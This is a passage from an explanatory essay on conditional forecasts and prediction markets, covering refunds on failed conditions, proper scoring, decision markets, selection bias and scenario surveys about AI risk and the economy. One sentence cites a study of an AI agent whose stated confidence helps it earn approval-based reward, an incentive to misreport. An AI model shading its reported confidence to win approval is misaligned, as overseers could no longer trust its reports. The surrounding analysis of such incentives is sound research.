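Manifold's loans reduce the problem further. Users can borrow back between 1% and 3% of the value of their positions each day without interest, up to limits, so a trader can recover much of the stake within months. Paying members can borrow more at 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year, which is more than twice the interest rate in this example. Markets with ten or fewer traders do not qualify for loans, which could exclude many obscure conditionals.

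Forecasting on Metaculus doesn't tie up money, but thinking carefully about q still takes time. A forecaster who replaces a careless 0.50 with an accurate 0.70 improves their expected Brier score by 0.04 if X occurs. When p is 0.20, the overall expected improvement is only 0.008.

### The dispute over the 2024 election markets

In 2024 people used conditional markets to argue about which candidates the Democrats should choose. *Prediction Markets Suggest Replacing Biden*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that Manifold's traders expected the party to do better without him. After Harris became the candidate, Manifold ran a market on how likely she was to win with each possible running mate. That market prompted a critical post on the forum LessWrong, *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage*.

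The critic mainly complained about candidates whom Harris was clearly not going to pick. If you knew that one of their prices was absurd, you could not profit from correcting it, because Manifold would return your stake when she picked someone else and keep its share of the fees. You would lock up your mana for a month and be certain to lose 1%. The prices of the unlikely candidates therefore reflected their popularity. The critic thought that even for the serious contenders, the lost fees would keep skilled traders away if the prices were only slightly wrong. The critic cited Nate Silver's argument that choosing Shapiro over Walz could not plausibly change Harris's chances by 13 points, and concluded that people should almost never take conditional prediction markets seriously.

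One reader replied that this went too far. Nearly all the running-mate markets were very likely to resolve N/A, but many conditional markets have a condition with a probability near 50%, such as a market on how many people will cross the border if the Republicans win the presidency. Traders in those markets still have a good reason to correct the price. The reader added that Shapiro's price had been a reasonable 46% for most of the market's life.

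The locked-capital calculation suggests that both of them were right, but about different markets. Suppose a share costs 0.50 and the market lasts a month. A 1% fee costs 0.005, and a month's interest costs about 0.002 if mana could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Correcting a 20-point error is then worthwhile if the condition's probability, p, is above about 3.5%, which includes any serious contender but excludes the long shots. For a two-point error, p must be above 35%. A condition with a 50% chance is good enough for an election a few weeks away, but over four years a trader would at best break even on a 20-point error. Many AI forecasts have both a long wait and an unlikely condition.

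Metaculus provides weak evidence that scoring works better than trading. Its forecasters, who had no stakes to lock up, gave Harris a 55% chance of winning with or without Shapiro as her running mate, which looks more sensible than a 13-point gap. But there were only 26 of them, and their "if no" branch covered every other running mate.

A commenter on *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* proposed letting people use the same stake in several markets when only one of the conditions can occur. Someone with $50 could trade $50 on every running mate, because all but one of those bets would be refunded. In a conditional pair, one stake could back both a bet on q and a bet on r. If both prices were wrong by 20 points, the trader would expect to gain $0.20 a share whichever branch happened. If only q were wrong, the expected gain would again be $0.20p a share.

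### Shares that pay on N/A

Another proposal is to let people buy N/A as an outcome. In a market on whether Manifold would adopt this idea, users described a system with YES, NO and N/A shares, each of which would pay 1 mana if its outcome occurred. Nobody would need to reverse trades after a failed condition, because people who wanted their stake back in that case would already hold N/A shares.

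In their example, an automated trader starts with a pool of 1,000 shares of each kind. When someone pays 100 mana, the pool creates 100 new shares of each kind, which brings it to 1,100 of each. It then hands over enough YES shares to bring the product of the three quantities back to 1,000³. That leaves 1,000³ ÷ (1,100 × 1,100) = 826 YES shares in the pool, so the buyer gets 274. They are worth 274 mana if the result is YES and nothing if it is N/A. Ignoring N/A, the market's probability of YES rises from 50% to 57%. (The proposal has 726 shares and 60%, because of a slip in the subtraction.)

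By default, most users would receive the 100 new N/A shares along with their YES shares, so they would get their 100 mana back if X fails. In exchange, they would receive only 191 YES shares instead of 274. Users would be able to see the price of the refund, which Manifold used to include for free, and the market's probability that X fails.

The drawback is that someone could buy only N/A shares and then campaign for an N/A resolution. This would be more of a danger in a market where the creator judges the result than in one where the condition is a published score on evaluation E. Manifold does not seem to have adopted the idea. Early in 2025, traders gave it a 7% chance of being adopted by the end of the year, and the site's FAQ in 2026 still describes N/A as a reversal of trades.

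### One market over all four results

N/A shares treat every case where X fails as the same. A combined market separates these cases by offering one share for each of the four combinations of X and Y. If the prices matched the forecaster's beliefs in the running example, "X and Y" and "X without Y" would cost $0.10 each, "Y without X" $0.08 and "neither" $0.72.

Exactly one of these shares pays $1, so nothing is void. Anyone can calculate the conditional probabilities by division, with q = 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.50 and r = 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.72) = 0.10. People have used this method with separate markets for years. Before the 2008 US election, Midas Oracle's *VP conditional probabilities* divided the odds on the betting exchange Betfair that each politician would become vice president by the odds that the party would nominate that politician, to estimate how likely the party was to win with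 that person on the ticket. The post includes a warning that the markets were thin.

Bailey shows how to rebuild a refundable bet from the four shares. Say you want to spend $0.50 on "if X, then Y". You first buy half a share in each of the two results where X fails, which costs 0.50 × 0.80 = $0.40. You spend the remaining $0.10 on one share of "X and Y". You get $1 if both happen, nothing if X happens without Y, and your $0.50 back if X fails. The software could do this in the background.

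This arrangement also removes the clawback, so nobody has to recover money from you later. In the earlier example, you paid €50 for 100 shares and sold them for €75. Bailey works through the equivalent trades in a combined market, which leave you with all the money you put in, plus shares that pay €25 if the condition occurs. You can keep these shares or sell them. If p is 0.20, they should sell for about €5, which is the expected value of the payout.

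Correcting a wrong q can also take far less capital. The trader who believes q is 0.70 thinks a share in "X and Y" is worth 0.20 × 0.70 = $0.14, and can buy it for $0.10. The expected profit is $0.04, as before, but four years' interest on the stake is $0.02, so the trade is now worthwhile. A smaller p would reduce the profit and the interest by the same proportion.

However, the trader is now also betting on X. Someone who thinks p is 0.10 values the share at only $0.07, and would expect to lose money by buying it even if they were right about q. They can protect themselves by adding shares that pay when X fails, but that ties up $0.50 again, as much as the original bet. No design removes this trade-off, because the bet is expensive due to the money held in reserve for a refund.

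Unlikely conditions would still be hard to price accurately. If p is 0.20, an error of one cent in the price of "X and Y" changes the calculated q by five percentage points. If p is 0.02, the same error changes it by 50 points. Bailey expects that shares in an unlikely option could also have less money available to trade against, and suggests running a separate automated trader for the conditional bets to compensate. Publishing a low p might discourage people from correcting q by showing them how little they stand to gain. But Bailey doubts that hiding p would be better, since the market might then depend on traders who could not work it out for themselves.

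## Does cancelling the score keep forecasters honest?

A refund can make a wrong forecast hardly worth correcting, but it gives nobody a reason to lie about q, as long as two assumptions hold. Suppose a forecaster believes q, reports f, and receives a Brier score if X occurs and a fixed score c if it does not. The expected score is

p[q(1 − q) + (f − q)²] + (1 − p)c

The report f affects the expected score only through (f − q)², which is smallest when f = q. A low p weakens the incentive to be honest but never reverses it. In the running example, where p is 0.20 and q is 0.50, reporting 0.80 worsens the expected score by 0.20 × 0.09 = 0.018, whatever c is.

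Giving no score works the same way as giving a constant score. Free credit (c = 0) and automatic blame (c = 1) are also constants, and they distort which conditions people choose rather than their forecasts for a given condition. Even the rival who exploited free credit with a 95% forecast would have improved their expected score from 0.009 to 0.005 by reporting the true probability of 50%.

One assumption is that c does not depend on the report. A scorer who marks every untested claim true breaks it, because the score when X fails is then (f − 1)², and the forecaster in the running example does best by reporting 0.90. The other assumption is that the forecaster cannot influence whether X occurs. Most work on scoring rules leaves this assumption unstated, but Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*,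 point out that McCarthy stated it in 1956. He also applied it to the person paying for the forecast.

The second assumption, that p does not depend on f, is safe if X is an earthquake. But if X is a pause in development, a release or a new rule, the people who decide on it may read the forecast first, in which case p depends on f.

### When the forecast helps to make the decision

Say an AI company will either release a model now or pause for more testing, and will take whichever option has the lower forecast chance of a serious incident. The current forecasts are 40% if it releases and 20% if it pauses. The company pays anyone who updates a forecast according to how much the update improves its Brier score, and it voids the forecast for the option it does not take. A forecaster finds evidence that the risk of releasing is only 25%, and agrees with the 20% for pausing.

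If the forecaster reports this honestly, the company still pauses, the improved forecast is void, and the forecaster earns nothing. But suppose the forecaster also falsely claims that pausing carries a 30% risk. The company then releases the model and pays for the improvement to the "release" forecast, which the forecaster expects to be (0.40 − 0.25)² = 0.0225. The false claim leads the company to choose the riskier option and is never scored, because the whole "pause" forecast is void.

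In a decision market, someone uses the prices of conditional markets to choose which condition to bring about. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the idea in 1999, with refunds for the options not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company using such a market to choose between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the market's estimate for wind already matched their own. If the expert falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns an expected 2/9 of a point for lowering the market's estimate of solar's chance.

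A lone forecaster paid only for accuracy can have a similar motive, because some options are easier to predict than others. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%, and the decision maker picks the option with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 on the first option (lower is better). If the forecaster instead reports a 20% chance for the first option, the decision maker picks the second, where the expected score is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19.

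These forecasters care what the company does only because it affects their score, but many real forecasters would also have a stake in the decision itself. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the example of a mayor who is choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony and takes advice from a weather forecaster related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes compensating forecasters for what they lose when an honest report leads to a decision they dislike. The mayor can do this exactly only by knowing how much the forecaster stands to gain, and a rough idea limits the incentive to lie without removing it. An AI company's employees would have a similar conflict of interest if their employer asked them what a pause would do.

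AI systems can have the same conflict of interest. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses an agent that receives a proper score for its stated confidence on every task. The agent also earns a reward that depends on approval, and its stated confidence helps it win that approval.

### Choosing at random and dividing by the odds

Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* how to restore the incentive to forecast honestly. The decision maker picks an option at random, giving every option some chance of being chosen, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the option picked. If an option has probability d and the forecaster expects a score of s if it is picked, it contributes d × (s ÷ d) = s to the forecaster's expected total. Since d cancels, the forecaster gains nothing by changing the odds that an option is picked.

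Suppose the AI company follows the forecasts 95% of the time and takes the other option 5% of the time. The forecaster's expected earnings are now:

| Option | Honest report (pausing: 20%) | False report (pausing: 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.05 × 0.0225 ÷ 0.05 = 0.0225 | 0.95 × 0.0225 ÷ 0.95 = 0.0225 |
| Pause | 0 | 0.05 × (−0.01) ÷ 0.05 = −0.01 |
| Total | 0.0225 | 0.0125 |

The lie about pausing now costs something, because the company might pause anyway and would then multiply the penalty by 20.

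Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, work out the same rule for tradable shares. A share tied to an option with a 5% chance of being chosen pays $20 if the company takes that option and the outcome occurs, with no refund if the company does something else. If the outcome has a 30% chance under that option, the share is worth 0.05 × 0.30 × $20 = $0.30, so people can still read the price as a probability. Traders don't need to know each option's chance in advance, as long as they trust that none is zero.

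That proviso is essential. Two forecasters who disagree only about an option that the company will certainly reject expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer reporting their own belief. Chen and colleagues proved that strict honesty is possible if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

So the company must sometimes release a model that it has good reason to think is the riskier choice. It can do this less often, but the scores then become noisier. Consider a forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. On a branch with probability 0.05, the adjusted score is 0.25 × 20 = 5 one time in twenty and zero otherwise. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is 1.09, all of it due to the company's random choice. A scorer would need 475 independent forecasts of this kind to reduce the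 standard error of the average to 0.05. The company's largest possible payment also rises without limit as the branch's probability falls towards zero.

Several other methods avoid choosing an option at random by asking experts for less information or by changing who competes. The company can ask one expert which option to take and pay the expert according to how well things turn out. Chen and colleagues show that this can elicit an honest recommendation. Boeken and colleagues add a bonus for accuracy about the recommended option, small enough that the expert never gains by recommending a worse one. To set the bonus, the company must already know the smallest gap in value between any two options. It also gets no reliable forecasts for the options it rejects.

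*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other, so that one gains only what the others lose. If two forecasters know the same things and one is honest, the other can at best tie on any option, so it has no reason to steer the choice. In a toy environment, AI models trained this way did not learn to influence outcomes through their predictions, even when the environment rewarded it. The argument weakens when one forecaster knows more about a particular option, since the solar expert could still gain by steering the company toward solar.

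Keeping reports secret can sometimes replace choosing the decision at random. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report simultaneously, without seeing the reports against which they will be judged. Because nobody can be sure which decision will follow, a fixed decision rule still gives them a strict incentive to be honest under certain conditions.

### Why the worse coin costs more

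Even if every forecaster is honest, q may be the wrong number for making a decision. It is the chance of Y in cases where X happens, and those cases can differ from the rest in ways that X did not cause. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight cites markets on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022. The markets implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and a 5.4% chance if it did not. Some of the gap could come from the danger of clashes over the zone, and some could arise because declaring one would be evidence of how aggressive NATO's leaders already were.

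Dynomight later devised an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Each coin has its own market, and a day before trading ends, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. Once trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 a share if it lands heads, and refunds everyone in the other market.

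Coin A is slightly better, so it seems that its shares should cost more. But think about buying a share in B at a price u before the truth comes out. If B always lands heads, its price will rise above A's, the organiser will flip it, and you will receive $1. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and you will get u back. The share is therefore worth

0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × u

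At a price of $0.60, this comes to $0.836. Buying remains profitable until u reaches $1, while a share in A is worth only $0.60. Buyers of B get their money back in exactly the cases where B is bad.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts how Bolton Bailey, who also proposed the combined markets described earlier, ran this experiment on Manifold. According to Dynomight, traders knew that A had the better chance of heads and still bid B's price far above A's. Their bids were honest and correct, because B is almost certain to land heads if the organiser flips it, and that is the conditional probability they were asked to estimate. A decision maker needs the probability that B would land heads if someone chose it regardless, which is 59%.

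Occasional random choices barely help if the ordinary bets still count. If, 5% of the time, the organiser chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin, they flip the wrong coin 2.5% of the time, and B is still worth about $0.98. Dividing each gain or loss by the chance of flipping that coin corrects the price. Buyers who pay u then expect to gain 0.59 × (1 − u) and lose 0.41 × u, and these are equal when u is $0.59. But in the rare cases where the organiser flips a coin that always lands tails, each buyer loses 40 times what they paid.

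### Price, information, decision

Dynomight concluded that conditional markets have the same weakness as observational studies, which find correlations but don't establish causes. This matters most for futarchy, Hanson's proposal that organisations and governments adopt the policies that markets predict will work best. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the price of B is misleading, but blames new information that arrives after traders set the price and before someone decides. In Bailey's experiment, the prices were right by the time the market closed.

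Dynomight's next version removes that escape. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the market closes at once, on a 2 everyone learns the truth about B, and on anything else nothing happens. The market is equally likely to close before or after the truth comes out. If B trades above A until then, a share in it is worth

u = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41u)

which gives about $0.74. If the market closes first, the organiser picks B, although A was better on everything anyone knew. The mistake costs one percentage point here, but B would trade above A even if its chance of always landing heads were 43%, and then the mistake would cost 17.

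Hanson accepts this too, and recommends treating "wait" as an option. Just before each time the organiser might decide, a new market would compare choosing A now, choosing B now and deciding later. A share in "B now" would be worth $0.59, because nobody could learn anything between the price and the flip.

The decision maker may also know things that traders don't. Suppose half of a company's models are sound, with a 2% chance of causing an incident after release, and half are flawed, with a 40% chance. If the company learns from private tests which are which and releases only the sound ones, an accurate forecast for "if the company releases this model" is 2%. Releasing a model without looking at the test results would carry a 21% risk. The models the company held back would each carry a 40% risk, so it would be a serious mistake to use the 2% forecast to argue for releasing one.

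Hanson calls this decision selection bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends letting people with inside information trade, measuring prices over a short, announced period, and paying extra for information just before it. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes an organisation would otherwise adopt, since failing to make a change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without the change, but not of what happens with it. A reader asked whether the markets would have to count only the random rejections. They probably would, given the $0.98 price of coin B.

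Both writers accept the arithmetic but disagree about how often the bias matters and whether a real decision can follow the market price closely enough to avoid it. Hanson considers large distortions rare, based on diagrams showing that most patterns of hidden information do not change which option the market prices favor. The diagrams cover only hypothetical cases, and he hoped to run laboratory experiments.

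Dynomight argues that a market's own price can cause a bias. Say a website will read a banned commenter's appeal only if a market gives it at least a 25% chance of success. The price is 30%, and you think the true chance is 20%. If you are right, other traders will probably push the price below 25% and void your bet, whereas the bet will probably stand if you are wrong. People who think the price is too high therefore stay away, and it remains too high. Hanson's short measuring period would help only if the well-informed sceptics had already traded by then.

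Dynomight's most reliable solution is to let bets count only when the choice is random. The organiser rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, they refund everyone and decide freely, using the prices if they like. On a 20, the bets stand and the organiser decides by coin toss. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* proposes the same method with a 0.1% chance of a random choice. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what choosing it would be evidence of, as well as by its effects.) To offset the low chance, the organiser would offer traders 1,000 times the usual reward, for example $10 million instead of $10,000. They could buy insurance against that payout for slightly more than $10,000.

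Commenters on the post objected that this would tie up traders' money. A shared stake, like the one proposed for the running-mate markets, would help here too, since the organiser could run 1,000 markets and announce that only one, chosen at random, will stand. A harder problem is that the scheme works only for decision makers who agree to it. One commenter wanted to know how a lawsuit would end if Apple brought one, but had no way to make Apple choose at random whether to sue. Outsiders forecasting what an AI company or a government will do have the same problem.

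### Which AI conditions are decisions?

Whether voiding is good enough depends on who settles the condition and on what the reader wants to learn from q.

| Condition (X) | What settles it | Could the forecast change p? | Does q measure the effect of X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake halts chip production | Nature | No | Very nearly |
| A system passes evaluation E | Mostly technical progress, partly a developer's choice to submit a system | Slightly | No, but q can still give a useful warning |
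| A company releases or withholds a model | The company, often after private tests | Yes, if the company consults it | Only if traders know what the company knows |
| A government imposes a pause or a new rule | Officials, perhaps after a scare | Yes, if officials consult it | Not if the scare also signals higher risk |

Voiding is fairly safe in the running example. Forecasters outside the AI companies can do little to make a system pass E, so voiding gives them no reason to misreport q. As an indicator, passing E only has to warn of an incident, not cause one. The conditions in METR's pilot were also mostly about AI capabilities, which eighteen survey participants were unlikely to influence.

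Cancelling the score may not keep a developer honest about its own forecast, since the developer can avoid being scored by delaying the test or declining to run it. For a pause or a new rule, people usually want to know whether the measure would reduce the risk. Even with honest traders, prices in a market that cancels trades when the condition fails can instead reflect how often incidents follow such measures. Governments may pause development because they have seen something alarming, so incidents could be more common after pauses than without them, even if every pause made an incident less likely.

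### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can also change Y without changing X. Suppose regulators see the 50% forecast in the running example and prepare for a system to pass E, which cuts the chance of an incident after a pass to 10%. If the forecaster then reports 10%, the regulators relax and the chance returns to 50%. If they prepare exactly when the forecast is above 30%, no value of q is correct. Boeken and colleagues give a similar case, in which a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise.

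Their first remedy is to add the regulators' response to the condition. The forecaster reports a 10% chance of an incident if a system passes and regulators have prepared, and a 50% chance if a system passes and they have not. Both numbers can be correct whatever the regulators do, as long as the forecast affects incidents only through the regulators' preparations.

But the existence of a correct forecast does not make it the most profitable one to report. Imagine that the regulators look at the forecast for the case where they prepare, and stop preparing if it falls below 15%, because the danger seems to have passed. If a system passes E, an honest report of 10% leads to no preparation and an expected Brier score of 0.25. A false report of 20% keeps the preparations going, and the expected score is 0.10 × 0.90 + (0.20 − 0.10)² = 0.10. In the earlier examples the lie concerned an option that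 nobody took. This time the scorer tests the false number itself, and it still beats the truth. (It also makes an incident less likely, so an accurate forecast can be the more harmful one.)

Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecast may influence the choice of branch in any way, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees honest conditional forecasts, except useless rules that give everyone the same score. The result doesn't apply to dividing by the odds, because that score also depends on the probability of the branch. The scorer must know that probability or estimate it without bias, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether such an estimate is possible.

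They offer another repair, which removes the advantage of easy questions. If n similar cases fall in the same branch and Y happens in a share s of them, the scorer gives a forecast f the score

(s − f)² − s(1 − s) ÷ (n − 1)

With ten cases, three incidents and a forecast of 50%, the formula gives 0.04 − 0.023 = 0.017. The subtraction removes the part of the error that comes from chance, so honest forecasters expect a score of zero in every branch and gain nothing by steering towards a predictable one. The formula needs at least two comparable cases in each branch that occurs. A company that makes hundreds of similar release decisions might have them, but a government considering its first pause on AI development would not.

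## What if the condition is nearly met, met late or cannot be checked?

In the running example, everyone knows on 1 January 2028 whether a system has passed evaluation E. Real conditions are often harder to settle. The best system may miss the pass mark by a point, or pass so late that Y has hardly any time to happen. Someone may want to score the forecast before the deadline, or the organisation that runs E may take it offline. Forecasters should know beforehand which rule applies in each case, though every rule has a weakness.

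| What happens | Usual rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The best system scores 79% and the pass mark is 80% | X failed, so q is void | The one-point gap may be luck |
| A system passes just before the deadline for Y | X occurred, so score q | Y has little time to happen, so q will look too high |
| The deadline for X is still in the future | Wait | Until then, the record contains only conditions that occurred early |
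| Nobody can run E any more | Use a backup that the question names, or void both q and r | The backup may be easier or harder, and whoever controls E can escape a score |

If E has 400 questions and a system's long-run success rate is 80%, its score on a single run will typically be off by about two points. That makes it tempting to count 79% as a pass, but leniency changes the question. Suppose the forecaster sees a further 5% chance of a near miss, after which the chance of an incident is 20%. If near misses count as passes, the right forecast is

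(0.20 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.11 ÷ 0.25 = 0.44

Someone who expects a lenient scorer should report 44%, and someone who expects a strict one should report 50%. The strict rule is harsh, but it lets forecasters know which number to give. The same is true of strict deadlines. Metaculus did not count Biden's withdrawal because it came six days too late.

When nobody can run E, the scorer doesn't know whether a system would have passed, so it would be a mistake to score r as though every system had failed. A question can avoid the problem by naming a backup source. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which surveyed economists and other forecasters. For a question about AI companies' revenue, they planned to use official disclosures or, if there were none, the median estimate from at least three reputable news outlets.

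They also chose default answers for cases where a statistic would lose its meaning. Participants were to enter −100% for economic growth if human economic activity ceased, and 0% for unemployment if nobody was working or looking for work. Defaults keep the forecasts scorable, but the unemployment default is odd because 0% normally means that everyone who wants a job has one.

### Settling part-way

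If the rules leave a question without a clear answer, the scorer can settle it at a value v between 0 and 1, which is called partial resolution. The Brier score of a forecast f is then (f − v)², and forecasters do best by reporting their expected value of v.

The simplest choice is to settle at 50-50, which needs no judgement once everyone agrees that the question is unanswerable. But 50% is a strong claim about an event that almost nobody expects. If the prediction that every bank would close settled at 50-50, a forecaster who had given it 2% would score 0.23, while one who had said 50% would score a perfect 0. The rule also distorts forecasts. Someone who believes an event is 90% likely, but sees a one-in-four chance of a 50-50 settlement, gets the best expected score by reporting 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80.

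Settling at the last market price (the Jeffrey value, with the market's q) avoids giving half credit to absurd claims, but it rewards traders for moving the price. Suppose a trader holds 1,000 shares in "if X, then Y", the price is $0.50, and X is about to fail. The market is thin, so buying another 100 shares at an average price of $0.60 pushes the market price to $0.70. If the market settles there, the trader gains $200 on the original shares and $10 on the new ones.

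In an ordinary market, this would cost the trader money. If the event has a 50% chance, 100 shares bought at $0.60 lose $10 on average, and the higher price doesn't help with the other 1,000 unless the trader can find someone to buy them. When the last price is also the settlement value, pushing it up raises the payout on all the trader's shares, which covers the cost of the push.

It can affect honest traders long before X fails. With p at 0.20, the market has an 80% chance of settling at its own price. If people expect that price to be $0.70, a share is worth 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.70 = $0.66 to someone who still thinks q is 50%. Traders on the other side can push the price down in the same way, so the result may depend on who has more money or trades last.

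Averaging the price over time makes manipulation more expensive. Suppose the market settles at the average over 30 days, and other traders bring the price back to $0.50 after one day at $0.70. The average is $0.507, so the trader gains $6.67 on the original 1,000 shares but loses $9.33 on the other 100. Pushing the price up would still be profitable for someone who started with more than 1,400 shares, or who could keep the price high for weeks. Averaging also reduces the effect of real news. If a discovery on the last day justifiably raises the price to $0.80, the settlement value rises only to $0.51.

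Outside judges who hold no shares have no financial reason to favour a high or low value. After X fails, a panel of them could estimate q, with each judge answering separately and the median used to limit the influence of any one eccentric judge. But if the judges look up the market price first, a manipulated price can influence their estimates. If they wait too long, they may know whether an incident happened without X and let that influence them too. The panel's estimate is also itself a forecast, so scoring against it measures only agreement with the panel. If the panel says 40%, a forecaster who said 50% gets a Brier score of 0.01, even though both numbers may be wrong.

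### Counting from the day X happens

Better question design reduces the need for partial resolution. The remedy for late conditions is to count the time allowed for Y from the date X happens. The running example instead has a fixed deadline for Y, the end of 2029. Suppose that after a pass, the chance of a first incident is the same in every month, given none so far, and there is a 50% chance of one within 30 months. The chance of an incident by the deadline would be 56% if the pass came at the start of 2027, leaving 36 months, but 43% if it came at the end of 2027, leaving 24. The forecaster has to combine both chances into a single q, along with a guess about when the pass will come.

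The problem is much worse when X and Y share a deadline. If both had until the end of 2029, a pass at the end of that November would leave one month for an incident, and the chance of one would be about 2%. A forecaster who gave 50%, which was sensible for an early pass, would look foolish for reasons unrelated to E.

The wording "an incident follows within 24 months of a pass" gives every pass the same amount of time. It requires a precise definition of the day X happens, because a company might pass E privately in March and publish the result in September. If the 24 months start at publication, an incident in June comes too early to count.

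A relative deadline also leaves r without a starting date, since there is no pass to count from. Counting from the end of 2027 would give r a starting date, but q and r would then cover different periods. If AI were becoming more dangerous every year for reasons unrelated to E, r would look worse because its period came later.

### A ladder of thresholds

A score of 79% is awkward mainly because the question has a single pass mark. A ladder asks for a forecast in each of several ranges. These numbers are consistent with the running example:

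| Best score on E by the end of 2027 | Probability | Chance of an incident in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 0.60 | 8% |
| 60% to 79% | 0.20 | 16% |
| 80% to 89% | 0.10 | 20% |
| 90% or more | 0.10 | 80% |

The bottom two rows average to the original q of 50%, and the top two to the r of 10%. The scorer tests the 16% forecast if the best system scores 79%, and the 20% forecast if it scores 80%. Those forecasts are close, so it hardly matters which side of the threshold the system falls on.

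The ladder also shows that the forecaster's worry is almost entirely about systems that score 90% or more. That forecast has only a 10% chance of being tested, half the chance that q had. A noisy result near 90% would also matter a great deal, because the forecast jumps from 20% to 80% there. Adding steps at 85% and 95% might smooth the jump, but each range would be even less likely to contain the result.

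Some ladders use overlapping conditions, such as "at least 60%" and "at least 80%". A best score of 85% would meet both, and a single incident would then settle both forecasts. Counting them as independent successes would exaggerate the forecaster's record.

### Three scenarios for the US economy

The ranges in the ladder cover every possible score, so exactly one always applies. Scenarios can cover every outcome in the same way when a condition is too broad for one test. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030 and asked for economic forecasts under each.

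In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and automated researchers do years of work in months or days. An ability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a person, but it doesn't have to be widely used.

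The economists' answers were:

| Scenario | Average probability | Median growth forecast, 2025–2029 | Median growth forecast, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% a year | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| No condition | – | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The first set of growth forecasts is consistent. Weighting each by its scenario's probability gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5%, although a group's median forecasts need not be this consistent. These figures don't show how uncertain the economists were about growth in the rapid scenario, for which their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts in 2045–2049 were 1% and 7%.

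As with a conditional pair, every participant has a forecast that can be scored whichever scenario comes true, but it may not be the most interesting forecast. The economists' own probabilities imply an 86% chance that their forecasts for rapid progress will never be scored.

The growth forecasts also varied less between surveys than the probabilities did. Karger and colleagues compared their results with a February 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance in LEAP and 10% in the main study. The median forecasts for growth to 2029 under rapid progress were much closer, at 3.0% and 3.3%. This suggests that the 14% is less firm than the growth forecast attached to it.

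### Who decides which scenario came true?

The survey asked participants to imagine a panel of AI experts, economists and policy specialists choosing the best-matching scenario at the end of 2030. The true branch is the scenario that the most panelists would pick. The 14% is therefore the economists' average probability that "rapid" would get the most votes. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, is less precise. It refers in one place to the chance of the rapid scenario "materializing" and in another to the chance that it will most closely match the world.

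A vote always produces a winner, barring a tie, but the winner may not have much support. If 40% of the panel chose moderate, 35% slow and 25% rapid, the scorer would use only the moderate forecasts, although most of the panel chose something else. If growth then turned out to be 2.5%, the economists' moderate forecast would be off by 0.1 points. If a few panellists changed their votes and slow won, the error would be 0.5 points, even though the economy and the forecasts were the same.

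Someone also has to convene the panel. LEAP would be an obvious candidate, but it is a three-year survey that started in 2025, so it will have finished well before the end of 2030.

The dates also allow an extreme case of the late condition, in which X could arrive after the period for Y has ended. The first growth forecast runs from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, but the panel votes at the end of 2030. If AI made a sudden leap in the summer of 2030, the panel might choose "rapid", and the scorer would test the 3.3% forecast against growth that happened before the leap. The forecasts for 2045–2049 avoid this problem, but nobody can score them until 2050.

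A scorer could fix the first growth question by asking the panel to vote on capabilities at an earlier date, or by measuring growth over the five years after the vote. Either change would alter what participants were forecasting, so it would require a new survey.

### Was the slowest scenario too advanced?

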